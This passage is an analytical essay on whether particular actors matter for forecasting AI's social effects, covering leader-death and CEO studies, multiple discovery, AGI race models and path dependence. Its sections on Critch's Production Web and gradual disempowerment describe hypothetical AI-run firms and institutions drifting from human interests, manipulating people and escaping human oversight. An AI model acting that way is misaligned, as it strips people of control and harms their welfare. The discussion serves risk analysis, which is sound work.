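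This suggests that a large population isn't enough to make a society predictable. In Enfascination's *How Asimov was right and wrong about social prediction*, the social scientist Seth Frey argues that the type of process matters more than the number of people. He uses a classification by the mathematician David Sumpter. Models do very well on statistical processes, such as voting, where individual choices are added up. They sometimes do well on interactive processes, such as the behaviour of crowds and social networks, and do much worse on highly structured ones, such as organisations. Researchers mostly avoid the fourth type, chaotic processes. The effects of AI could involve all four. The number of people who ask a chatbot for medical advice is a sum of individual choices, but a health ministry's response to them comes from a structured organisation.

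### What happens when a national leader dies

The arithmetic shows when actors could matter, but not how much they do. Simply comparing economic growth under different leaders would be misleading, because growth affects who stays in power. American presidents, for example, are more likely to win re-election in a boom.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or an accident. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash should have little to do with the economy. The study excluded assassinations because economic trouble might provoke them. Its data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 77 who died in office from natural causes or accidents, 57 had enough growth data around their deaths to be included.

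For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth per person in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they tested whether it changed more than usual. They squared each change, divided it by the variance expected from that country's ordinary ups and downs, and averaged the results. If leaders make no difference, the average should be about 1.

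| Leaders | Deaths | Ratio | Leader share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 24% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 38% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the ratio. If growth changes are 1.31 times as variable as they would be without leader effects, then 0.31/1.31, or about 24 per cent, of their variance comes from the change of leader. This is a rough, measured version of the actor share. Six of the 57 leaders are in neither the autocratic nor the democratic group.

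The average change in growth after a leader's death was only −0.1 percentage points a year, because growth improved after some deaths and worsened after others. An analyst who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that leaders don't matter. Growth in China rose from 1.7 per cent a year under Mao to 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash.

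Jones and Olken estimated that a leader whose quality is one standard deviation higher raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. Suppose a country would grow by 2 per cent a year under an average leader. A leader one standard deviation below average would reduce that to 0.5 per cent. A forecast of 2 per cent would still be right that incomes would rise, but it would greatly overstate how fast. In an autocracy, a leader that far below average would wipe out the growth.

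The share of the variance in growth that leaders account for also depends on how long a period the forecast covers. In the simple model that Jones and Olken use, most shocks to growth last a year, while a leader's effect continues for as long as the leader stays. A longer period therefore averages out shocks such as bad harvests, but not the effect of a president who is in office throughout. Leaders would account for only about 6 per cent of the variance over a single year, compared with 24 per cent over five.

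The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, Jones and Olken would still get a ratio this high about 6 per cent of the time. A different test, which ranks each change in growth against others in the same country, gave a probability of 2 per cent. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual at those dates.

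The contrast between autocracies and democracies fits the idea that institutions limit what one person can do. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects in countries without political parties and none where parties existed, though the group without parties included only nine leaders. They suggest that democracy could have protected Mozambique from Machel's policies but might have stopped Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China.

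Not everyone accepts this contrast between democracies and autocracies. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders contribute to growth. According to *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021), it found that leaders account for at least as much variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. Jones and Olken had only 22 deaths of democratic leaders to study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

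Berry and Fowler tried to determine how much of a leader's record is luck. They measured how closely economic growth followed the terms of actual leaders, then repeatedly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term the same. If only luck and long-term trends were at work, growth should follow the shuffled terms as closely as the real ones. It followed the real terms more closely, especially in autocracies, so leaders probably matter, which supports Jones and Olken. American governors affected crime and public spending but not their states' overall prosperity, so the same person might matter for one outcome and not for another. They found no comparable influence for mayors.

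Even if leaders matter, it may be impossible to tell which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. A forecaster who knew who would be president in 2035 might still not know which way to adjust her forecast.

### Chief executives

Company bosses may be a closer comparison for AI than heads of government. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) covers 449 chief executives of publicly traded American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After a sudden death, the firm's share price fell about 1 per cent on average over four days, relative to expectations, a drop that could be due to chance. But in a tenth of cases it fell at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose at least 11 per cent. Shares fell an average of 5.9 per cent when a young founder died and rose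 7 per cent when an old one did.

To check whether investors were right about how much these people mattered, Jenter and colleagues looked at how the firms did over the next three years. Firms in the third with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while those in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Investors apparently knew something about which executives were worth keeping.

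*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used records from 12,753 Danish firms and found that a chief executive's ten-day stay in hospital lowered operating profitability by about 0.5 percentage points. Because the study measures the effect of a boss's absence, it doesn't show how much would change if somebody else had the job.

Other researchers directly estimate how much of the variation in firms' performance is associated with who the chief executive is. *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) reports that most estimates are near 15 per cent. Luck can easily inflate such figures. Suppose 100 executives each serve for four years, and a coin toss decides whether each year is good or bad. About six will have four good years. Differences between the executives' averages will account for about a quarter of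 the variance, even though none of them affected the results.

Markus Fitza, a management researcher, studied the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that most of the effect on performance that published estimates attribute to chief executives could be chance (reported in Carrier Management, 2015). Quigley and Graffin replied that better statistical methods show an effect much larger than chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that these methods don't solve the problem of chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. When Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to firms, they found little evidence that chief executives affect performance.

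This is hard to reconcile with the share prices, but the type of firm may partly explain the difference. In the smallest third of firms that Jenter and colleagues studied, shares fell by an average of 6.7 per cent after a sudden death, while in the largest third they rose by 1.6 per cent. A founder who makes every decision in a small company probably matters more than a manager who takes over a large one with established products and a strong board.

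A leader's death can only show how the leader differed from the successor. Jones and Olken point out that if a country's leaders were all alike, economic growth wouldn't change when one of them died, however much power the office had. Similarly, a chief executive's death wouldn't change a company's growth if the board always hired someone to continue the same strategy.

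## Competition and replacement: why different actors may do the same thing

An individual can make little difference to an outcome even when few people are involved. Replacing a chief executive, for example, may change little if the board would hire someone similar. One reason is that somebody else may be ready to do the same thing, as when several inventors are working on the same device. Another is that anyone who acts differently may soon lose their position, as when a shop that charges too much goes out of business. Both could apply to AI, even though there are too few frontier developers for their differences to average out.

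### Inventions with several inventors

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas used scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks to list the discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently between 1420 and 1901. Kelly describes their work in *Progression of the Inevitable*. One of their cases is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the invention wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

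Robert Merton, another sociologist, held that even a discovery with only one known discoverer was about to be made by others too. Researchers often drop a project when they hear someone else is ahead, so nobody records a duplicate. In 1974, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American scientists whether anyone had anticipated their work. Of these, 46 per cent said it had happened once or twice, and 16 per cent said at least three times. But Merton's claim is hard to refute, because if no second discoverer turns up, he can say that the others had stopped looking.

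The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with similar ones to get 1,546 cases. The number of discoverers per case followed a *Poisson distribution*, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly concludes that who discovers what is essentially random.

Duplicate discoveries don't show that discoveries are inevitable, even if they make discoverers look interchangeable. Suppose that over some period each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, and that the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. Then 26 per cent of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37 per cent have exactly one, and 37 per cent remain unmade. For a particular discovery to have a 99 per cent chance of being made, the average would have to be about 4.6.

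The number of duplicates also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. Kelly accepts this. He cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but he doesn't think a bulb containing a coil of carbonised bamboo was inevitable. Suppose a lamp involves three design decisions with four options each, which gives 64 possible versions. If two inventors choose at random, both will make a lamp, but they have only a one in 64 chance of making the same version.

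Kelly's own descriptions are sometimes too loose. He suggests that if Darwin and Wallace had died young, somebody else would have discovered natural selection, perhaps Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. But Lamarck died in 1829, thirty years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and is known for a different theory, that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. He could count as a co-discoverer only if the discovery was evolution in general.

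To forecast social effects, one needs a description of the invention that is loose enough for several inventors to fit but specific enough to determine what happens next. "The transistor" isn't specific enough, because its effects depended on what companies and governments did with it. According to Kelly, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented one two months after Bell Labs did in the United States. The inventors were therefore replaceable, but Westinghouse saw no market for the transistor in France and closed the laboratory. France put its research money into nuclear power, while the United States modernised its telephones and invested heavily in semiconductors.

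### Competition between states

Those companies and governments may have less choice than they seem to. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, argues that military and economic competition can push societies onto the same path, whatever their members want. He calls this theory *military–economic adaptationism*. It works in three steps:

1. Societies vary. They use different technologies and organise work, government and war in different ways.
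2. They compete for territory, trade and security, and some of their arrangements make them richer or stronger than others.
3. The weaker arrangements disappear, either because stronger rivals defeat the societies that use them or because those societies copy the winners.

In the nineteenth century, a country that could move its army by rail had an advantage over a neighbour that couldn't. Even a king who hated railways had to build them or risk losing a war. So someone could have predicted that the great powers would build railways without knowing who would rule those countries. This reasoning wouldn't have predicted their marriage laws, which probably had little effect on who won wars.

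Dafoe thinks the theory holds only under certain conditions, most importantly the scale of the analysis. Someone who studies one factory for a year will mostly see managers, unions and engineers making choices, while someone who studies a continent over a century will mostly see the choices that survived. So it can be true both that people shape technology and that technology shapes society.

Replacement may take a century if weaker arrangements disappear only because their users grow more slowly. Suppose that firms with a new method produce 1 per cent of an industry's output, and that the ratio of their output to everyone else's rises by 5 per cent a year. They will need about 94 years to produce half of the industry's output and 188 to produce 99 per cent. If the ratio rises by 50 per cent a year, they will need about 11 and 23 years. Copying is usually much faster, but it requires someone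 to decide to copy.

Western powers threatened both Japan and China in the nineteenth century. Japan's Meiji government modernised the state, but China's Qing dynasty failed to. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, argue that states with a long history of weakness tend to copy foreign practices quickly, whereas long-dominant states may not notice that their own model is in crisis. They think it also matters whether leaders are willing to change and the elite is united. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but China's case shows how long a government can resist pressure to modernise. The Qing dynasty survived until 1912, seventy years after it lost the First Opium War to Britain.

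### Critch's Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applies similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is a social process that produces much the same result whichever agents carry it out. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group will get there even if different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers.

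Critch tells a story about a group of companies he calls the Production Web. Software firms start selling an AI assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, until they need nothing from companies outside the group. Within a few years, they replace nearly all their staff, who get very generous retirement packages. Their products are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are harming consumers.

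By the time people realise these companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

In a second version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict regulations relax them or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, because a company that automates less than its rivals loses business until it catches up or disappears. He argues that identifying such loops lets us predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first or who will automate them.

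Critch wrote all three versions, so their similar endings aren't evidence that the real world would end that way. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, questioned the ending in the comments on the post. He argued that if each company's AI really does serve its shareholders, it will automate, trade and produce as much as it can, but it will use the proceeds for the shareholders. They need water and air, so it will try to protect these as well. In his view, competition can explain why companies produce a lot, but it doesn't determine what society does with the proceeds.

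Critch replied that companies could drift away from their owners' interests even if their AI systems were quite well aligned with the owners. At first, an automated chief executive might meet the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them. Every board wishes the others would resume their meetings, but the boards can't agree to do it together.

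This disagreement is partly about how far a company falls behind ruthless rivals by looking after people. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year relative to a rival, then after 50 years its relative size will be about 60 per cent of what it was, so it may still be a large company. If it shrinks by 20 per cent a year, it will have practically vanished. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is very small. Critch agrees that it is small in the long run, but he expects ruthless companies to have a much bigger advantage early on.

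Both expect companies to automate and to invest very efficiently, but they disagree about whether people will benefit, which is what a social forecaster would most want to know.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) forecasts a direction of social change that doesn't depend on any particular company or leader. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes better than human experts in many fields. AI takes over jobs and business decisions. It produces much of what people read and watch, and may manipulate them. Governments become efficient bureaucracies run by AI, in which citizens have no real say. Eventually, institutions no longer serve human interests, and the change is practically impossible to reverse.

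The forecast is that human influence will decline, but influence is hard to measure. A forecaster could use workers' share of national income as an indicator of economic influence. But even if that share fell a long way, voters might still control the government and decide to tax the owners of AI.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection, that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In it, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to new technologies in the past. He thinks that people's expectations of AI could cause major upheavals even before it becomes very powerful, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money. He also quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares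 a technology to an open door that people can decide whether to walk through.

He also points out that Kulveit and colleagues rely on "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". Popper would advise looking for the conditions under which those trends would stop. One obvious condition that might stop them is a political movement against AI.

I think Jedlička is right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. In the third version of Critch's story, countries that regulate strictly fall behind those that don't. If that is realistic, opponents would have to win in several countries at about the same time. Jedlička's argument is therefore a good reason to be less confident that gradual disempowerment will happen, but not to expect that it won't.

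### Why firms might race against their own interests

Economists have studied this kind of trap by modelling the race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from safety to speed gets a firm to AGI sooner, which makes it more likely to arrive first but also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

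They found that if a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. They also found that above a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but races anyway.

In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained why firms may race to build AGI despite the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −200 whoever wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent in either case. A firm that wins can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival wins, it can expect −80. The firm would prefer that nobody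 built AGI, which would be worth 0, but if somebody is going to, it would rather do so itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such conditions a "suicide region" and argues that well-designed legal liability would discourage firms from releasing unsafe systems.

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. To predict whether limits on computing power would make AI safer, a forecaster would therefore have to count the developers, but might not need to know who they were.

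### When one reckless firm decides for everyone

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a contest in which each developer decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger but might trigger a catastrophe, and the overall risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Any stricter developer can loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. So the developers all end up equally reckless, even if they want very different things.

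When more than two developers compete, one of them slightly relaxing its safety precautions is less likely to change who wins. Developers therefore tend to be less reckless than when only two compete, which is the worst case. In the Chicago model, however, additional firms make the race more dangerous, so forecasters can't take for granted even whether more competition raises or lowers the danger.

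Identical behaviour is easy to mistake for evidence that actors don't matter. Let *x* be how loosely the developers restrict their AI, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe is simply *x*. By Polborn's reasoning, *N* developers can all stay at *x* only if

*x* / (1 − *x*) ≥ *απ*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *π*)).

Here *π* is how much the most reckless developer values winning, where avoiding a catastrophe counts as 1, and *α* is how strongly an advantage decides the winner. Suppose there are three developers and *α* is 2. If *π* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.19, and the lowest risk the three can sustain is 16 per cent. If someone replaces the most reckless developer's leaders with people who value winning at 0.1, like those at the other two, that risk drops to 4 per cent.

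An observer would see three developers behaving identically in both cases. Replacing the leaders of either of the two more careful developers would change nothing, unless the new leaders were more reckless than those of the third. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) suggests that who controls AGI development might matter less than how we handle the fight for control. In Polborn's model, whether it matters who is in control depends on which developer's leaders change.

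### Slowing down alone or together

The Chicago authors argue that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing developers to estimate how much this would help. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it is better than human scientists in every field.

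If the developers race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that limits the computing power they all put into making AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If only one developer slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how strong competition must be to make developers race that fast. The numbers therefore aren't evidence about the real risk, and his model can't show that competition is why developers hurry. But it helps to explain why a developer might be reluctant to slow down alone.

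Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

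One would expect this if competition limits what a cautious company can do. But it is only one case, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done under different leaders. Anthropic also already had competitors when it made the original pledge, and OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks in 2026. If Anthropic follows the new policy, a forecaster must know how far ahead it is to predict whether it will pause.

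### Technologies that societies did without

Successful societies have used different technologies and forms of government, which one would not expect if competition forced every society onto the same path. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives several examples in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, a Native American city, became complex and powerful without a writing system. Navigators in the Marshall Islands used charts made of sticks, and the Khitan, who ruled much of northern China, had an unusual dual system of government.

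Cahokia is a weak test, because its people may never have had the chance to adopt writing. Japan is a better one, because it gave up guns it already had. But after a century of civil war, Japan had more than two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, who had few foreign enemies. It rearmed in the nineteenth century, after Western warships arrived. This fits Dafoe's theory quite well, since a country without dangerous rivals can safely do without a weapon.

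Defenders of the theory could use that explanation as an excuse unless they measure competition separately, for example by counting wars or hostile neighbours, before they look at which technologies a society used.

Maas worries about a similar trick, in which people dismiss an inconvenient case by saying that the society wasn't a real technological civilisation. If they define a civilisation as a society with certain technologies, then all civilisations have them by definition. He considers several other definitions, based for example on monuments, human welfare or survival, and finds that none justifies ignoring premodern societies.

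He also warns about survivorship bias. If we look only at the societies that lasted, we may think everything they did was necessary for survival. Some tribes without central bureaucracies did well alongside empires, and some advanced states lost to rivals that lacked their technology. Many of the losers and outsiders left few traces. For example, in the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers at Peshawar between 400 and 700 feet tall, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and they eventually burned down.

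The economic historian Robert Heilbroner gave a better reason to prefer modern cases. He argued that we can say much more about the path of technical change in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome, because capitalism guided how people used inventions. Maas finds this view the most interesting but points out that historians still disagree about the causes of the industrial revolution, so we can't be sure which earlier technologies were dead ends. For AI, I would still give more weight to modern market economies, where the companies that build it operate. But the history of the transistor suggests that even there, two rich countries could use the same invention very differently.

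### When competition leaves room for choice

Competition makes individual actors less important only when it is strong enough to punish those who behave differently. It is likely to be too weak if there are few rivals, if they have large reserves, if mistakes take a long time to show up, or if the rivals can enforce an agreement.

Suppose some profitable use of AI is so unpleasant that each company has only a 10 per cent chance of being willing to try it. If there are 50 companies and they decide independently, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will, and the others may have to follow. With three companies, the chance is 27 per cent. So a small industry can refuse for a long time to do something profitable, especially if newcomers can't afford to enter. But the companies in a small industry may still be very afraid of each other, as Polborn's two developers are.

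A company that has 30 billion dollars in reserves and loses 5 billion a year by being careful can continue for six years. During that time, its choices depend on what its leaders and investors want. The same reserves would let a reckless company keep making mistakes, so reserves make a company's behavior harder to predict but not necessarily better.

Slow feedback has a similar effect. A restaurant that serves bad food may lose its customers within weeks, but if a government weakens its universities, the economy may not suffer for twenty years, by which time the people responsible will probably have retired. Competition might still correct the mistake eventually, but someone forecasting ten years ahead can't rely on that.

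An agreement can remove the pressure if breaking it costs a developer more than it gains. If a developer could gain 2 billion dollars by secretly moving faster than the agreement allows, and had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than 5 billion dollars. Even without fines, two firms may hold back if each can see what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two equally advanced firms can both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than current safety measures can handle, but they race once it is far beyond that point. Gan notes that this restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide how capable their systems are.

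The agreement that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is much weaker than this. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, it wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would still gain just as much from speeding up.

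## Path dependence: when the pattern is predictable and the winner is not

Competition sometimes leaves one firm with almost the whole market, and an accident in the first few months may decide which firm. This is an example of *path dependence*, in which a later outcome depends on early events, including small or accidental ones. A forecaster may then know that one firm will dominate an industry without knowing which one. Whether she can still predict the effect on society depends on what the possible winners would do with their position.

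### The Pólya urn

The *Pólya urn*, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple model of path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the balls are customers and the colours are products, each new customer buys the same product as a randomly chosen earlier customer.

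If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next has a 2/3 chance of being red. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same chance, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained zero, one or two red balls.

The same holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has a probability of *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 has a 1 in 101 chance.

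Each new ball changes the share of red less than the one before. Once there are 1,000 balls, a single draw can't move it by more than 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

The early draws matter most. Knowing the first *n* draws removes, on average, *n*/(*n* + 2) of the variance in the final share, so two draws remove half of it and ten remove 83 per cent. A forecaster who knows nothing about the final share at the start can make a fairly good guess after ten draws.

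Both colours usually keep a sizeable share in this urn. That changes if the advantage of being ahead is stronger than proportional. Let *x* be the share of red balls, and let the chance of adding another red one be

*x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).

Red has a 69 per cent chance of getting the next ball when it has 60 per cent of the balls, and a 94 per cent chance when it has 80 per cent, so a lead tends to grow. Gottfried and Grosskinsky explain in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) that under rules like this, one colour gets all but a finite number of the balls with probability 1, so its share approaches 100 per cent.

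To see why, imagine that each colour gains balls independently, and that a colour with *k* balls gains its next one after a random time averaging 1/*k*² minutes. If these times are exponentially distributed, the sequence of colours has the same probabilities as in the urn. Starting from one ball, a colour needs on average 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … minutes to gain infinitely many, which is only about 1.64 minutes. When the first colour reaches that point, the other still has a finite number, and that is all it ever gets in the urn. In the ordinary urn the average times are 1/*k* minutes, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so neither colour gains infinitely many balls in a finite time and both keep growing.

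Since the colours start equal, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. But once the first ball is drawn, its colour has about an 88 per cent chance of winning and a 54 per cent chance of being drawn every time after that.

In a larger market, even a small lead usually decides the winner. A formula reviewed by Gottfried and Grosskinsky implies that, under the squared rule, a company with 5,058 customers has about a 98 per cent chance of beating an equally attractive rival with 4,942. If one product is better, it is more likely to win but can still lose.

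### Arthur's competing technologies

Economists had long known about such races. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but nobody could say which firm that would be. The economist Brian Arthur proposed treating a market's growth as a random process. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he argued that chance events can lead an economy into *lock-in*, a state that is very hard to leave.

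He had already set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment. Suppose each buyer values the technology she prefers at 10 and the other at 6.

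With *constant returns*, these values never change, so each buyer follows her own taste. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each buyer, like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. After 10,000 buyers, the lead has a spread of 100 buyers, or only half a percentage point in A's market share. The forecaster can therefore predict an almost even split without knowing who bought first.

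With *increasing returns*, a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. For example, a track gauge is more useful to a railway if many connecting railways use it too, and engineers can improve a machine as they learn from its users. Suppose some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B, each by 4 units of value, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Someone who prefers A will buy it unless B is more than 40 buyers ahead, because a lead of 40 only offsets her preference. Once either technology leads by 41, everybody buys it and its lead keeps growing.

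On average, it takes 41² = 1,681 buyers to reach this point. The forecaster can be practically certain that one technology will take over, and can estimate when, but has only a 50 per cent chance of guessing which one. If those who prefer A valued it at 14 instead of 10, they would keep choosing it until B led by 81. A would then have an 81/(81 + 41), or 66 per cent, chance of winning, so knowing what buyers want would improve the forecast but still leave the winner uncertain.

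The timing of a government's intervention also matters. If A leads by 50, a subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 will persuade buyers who prefer B to choose it, because A's lead is worth 5 to them and their preference for B is worth 4. If A leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to be more than 96. Arthur warns that a subsidy large enough to revive B could drive A out instead.

But increasing returns don't always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that the benefits of further use may run out, in which case both technologies can survive. Buyers' needs may also differ too much for one technology to suit them all. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine until the 1920s, because one worked well only with a narrow range of cotton and not every manufacturer could get the same cotton.

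### Did the wrong keyboard win?

In Arthur's model, the worse technology can win because people stop buying the better one before anyone finds out how good it could have become. He suggests that steam engines might have been better for cars than petrol engines if engineers had developed them properly. His most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David also used to argue that historical accidents can decide a standard.

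In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the QWERTY layout in 1873 so that his machine's typing bars would jam less often. Remington produced about 1,000 of these typewriters. Employers bought them, so typists learned QWERTY, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers had to adopt it. The rival Dvorak keyboard appeared in 1932. Arthur cites a report that it was 35 per cent faster, but few people switched.

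Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is better than QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters relied on a 1944 US Navy study, for which the Navy selected just fourteen typists, according to MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*. Typists who retrained on Dvorak became up to 75 per cent faster. But the Navy measured their improvement from the first day of training to the last, while for a QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four, which hid part of that group's improvement. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that a 1956 government study found QWERTY at least as efficient, and that later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

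QWERTY is weak evidence that bad standards win, but it doesn't show that the best standard wins either. Its early rivals were other keyboards of the 1870s, so comparing it with the Dvorak keyboard, which appeared almost sixty years later, can't explain why it beat them. If several layouts were about equally good, an accident could have determined which one won without leaving typists much worse off.

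Someone in 1873 forecasting how typewriters would change office work could have ignored the order of the keys.

### Eight versions of the same market

Nobody can rerun history from 1873 to see whether a different keyboard would win. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running several copies of a market at the same time. For their project, Music Lab, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers and young adults, and divided them almost equally between two experiments. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

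A fifth of the participants chose independently, knowing only the names of the bands and songs. The rest could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these people to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and showed them only the download counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, those who could see the download counts also saw the most popular songs at the top.

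In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's success was also less predictable, in that its market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A record company could have tested all 48 songs beforehand and still signed the wrong band. But someone who predicted only that download counts would make the market more unequal would have been right in all 16 cases.

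Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one. About 36 per cent of participants in the first were female, compared with 74 per cent in the second, though the researchers doubt that this made a substantial difference. The order of the songs could also have had an effect, since people who ignore download counts may still click on whatever tops a list.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs tended to recover. Whoever controls the ranking can therefore deliberately cause the early events that decide a winner.

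### The American car industry

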